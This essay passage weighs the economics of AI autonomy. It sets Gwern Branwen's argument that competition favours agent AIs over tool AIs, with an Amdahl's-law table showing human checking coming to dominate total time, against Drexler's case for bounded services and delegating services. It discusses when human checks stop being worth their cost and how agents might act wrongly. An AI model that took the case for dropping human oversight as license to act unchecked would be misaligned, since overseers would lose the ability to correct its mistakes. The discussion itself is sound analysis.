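Routers and small models can make bounded services cheaper, but a buyer may still want a system that acts without being asked at every step. Autonomy and capability are separate features, and a buyer may have enough of one but want more of the other. Suppose the shopkeeper's AI system already answers every accounting question correctly. The shopkeeper would pay nothing for a more capable one. But if they spend five hours a week copying its answers into forms, and value their time at $30 an hour, they would pay up to $150 a week for a system that filled in the forms itself. A pharmaceutical company might instead want a system that is much better at proposing drugs but never runs experiments on its own.

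Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition favours agents, which act on their own, over tools, which give people information or advice and leave the decisions to them. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate the total time. For example, if an AI system needs 90 minutes for a job and a person then needs 10 minutes to check it, a faster AI can never bring the total below 10 minutes.

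| Speed of AI system | AI time | Checking time | Total | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 minutes | 10 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 92% |

Removing the check would save only a tenth of the time at first but more than nine tenths by the end. Improvements in AI can therefore increase demand for autonomy even when customers have no use for better answers.

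Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, run its own experiments and decide when to stop will often learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by giving advice and taking no other action. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out the harm done when the agent acts wrongly.

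That cost limits demand for autonomy. If the 10-minute check costs $10 and catches one serious mistake in every 1,000 jobs, it is worth keeping when a mistake costs more than $10,000. If the system improves to one such mistake in 10,000 jobs, that threshold rises to $100,000. Greater reliability therefore makes people willing to hand over more important work. Checks may also stop being useful, as happened in computer-assisted chess contests. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players were increasingly winning because their human opponents had made mistakes. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

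Drexler agrees that competition will favour AI control of fast decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different because their quality matters more than their speed. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. If a company's board takes a week to choose a plan that takes a year to carry out, removing the board would save less than 2% of the time. People can also approve rapid responses in advance, as in American nuclear strategy, so human control of the strategy need not slow down the response.

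This answer works well for a few important decisions but is less convincing for the thousands of small ones. Suppose a manager gives AI services 40 instructions a day and each takes 3 minutes to write. An agent that could work from one general goal would save the manager two hours a day. At $60 an hour, the manager would pay up to $120 a day more for the agent than for the services, which contradicts the claim that general agents offer nothing extra.

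Drexler's best reply is that another service can do the delegating. In the later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how institutions carry out large projects. Several systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems do the tasks within fixed budgets, and others monitor the results. No single agent needs to pursue an open-ended goal. He also argues that "agentic" products already work largely this way, by organising bounded tasks.

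The delegating service reduces the extra amount that the manager would pay for a general agent only if it needs few instructions itself. The more it can do with a vague goal, the more it resembles a general agent to the manager. Its internal structure is still different, so engineers can test separate components more easily and competing systems can check one another's work. Buyers will pay for these advantages if the advantages reduce their own losses, but they have less reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people.

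Some critics of AI companies consider the demand for agents obvious. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, says that companies are making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. That is probably true of many products, but most of them could still count as bounded services in Drexler's sense. A coding agent that works alone for a day and stops when the program passes its tests has a lot of autonomy but a limited task. Its commercial success would support Branwen's argument against tools without refuting Drexler's argument about open-ended agents.

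Drexler nevertheless thought in 2019 that people would probably build such agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many wanted to achieve artificial general intelligence.
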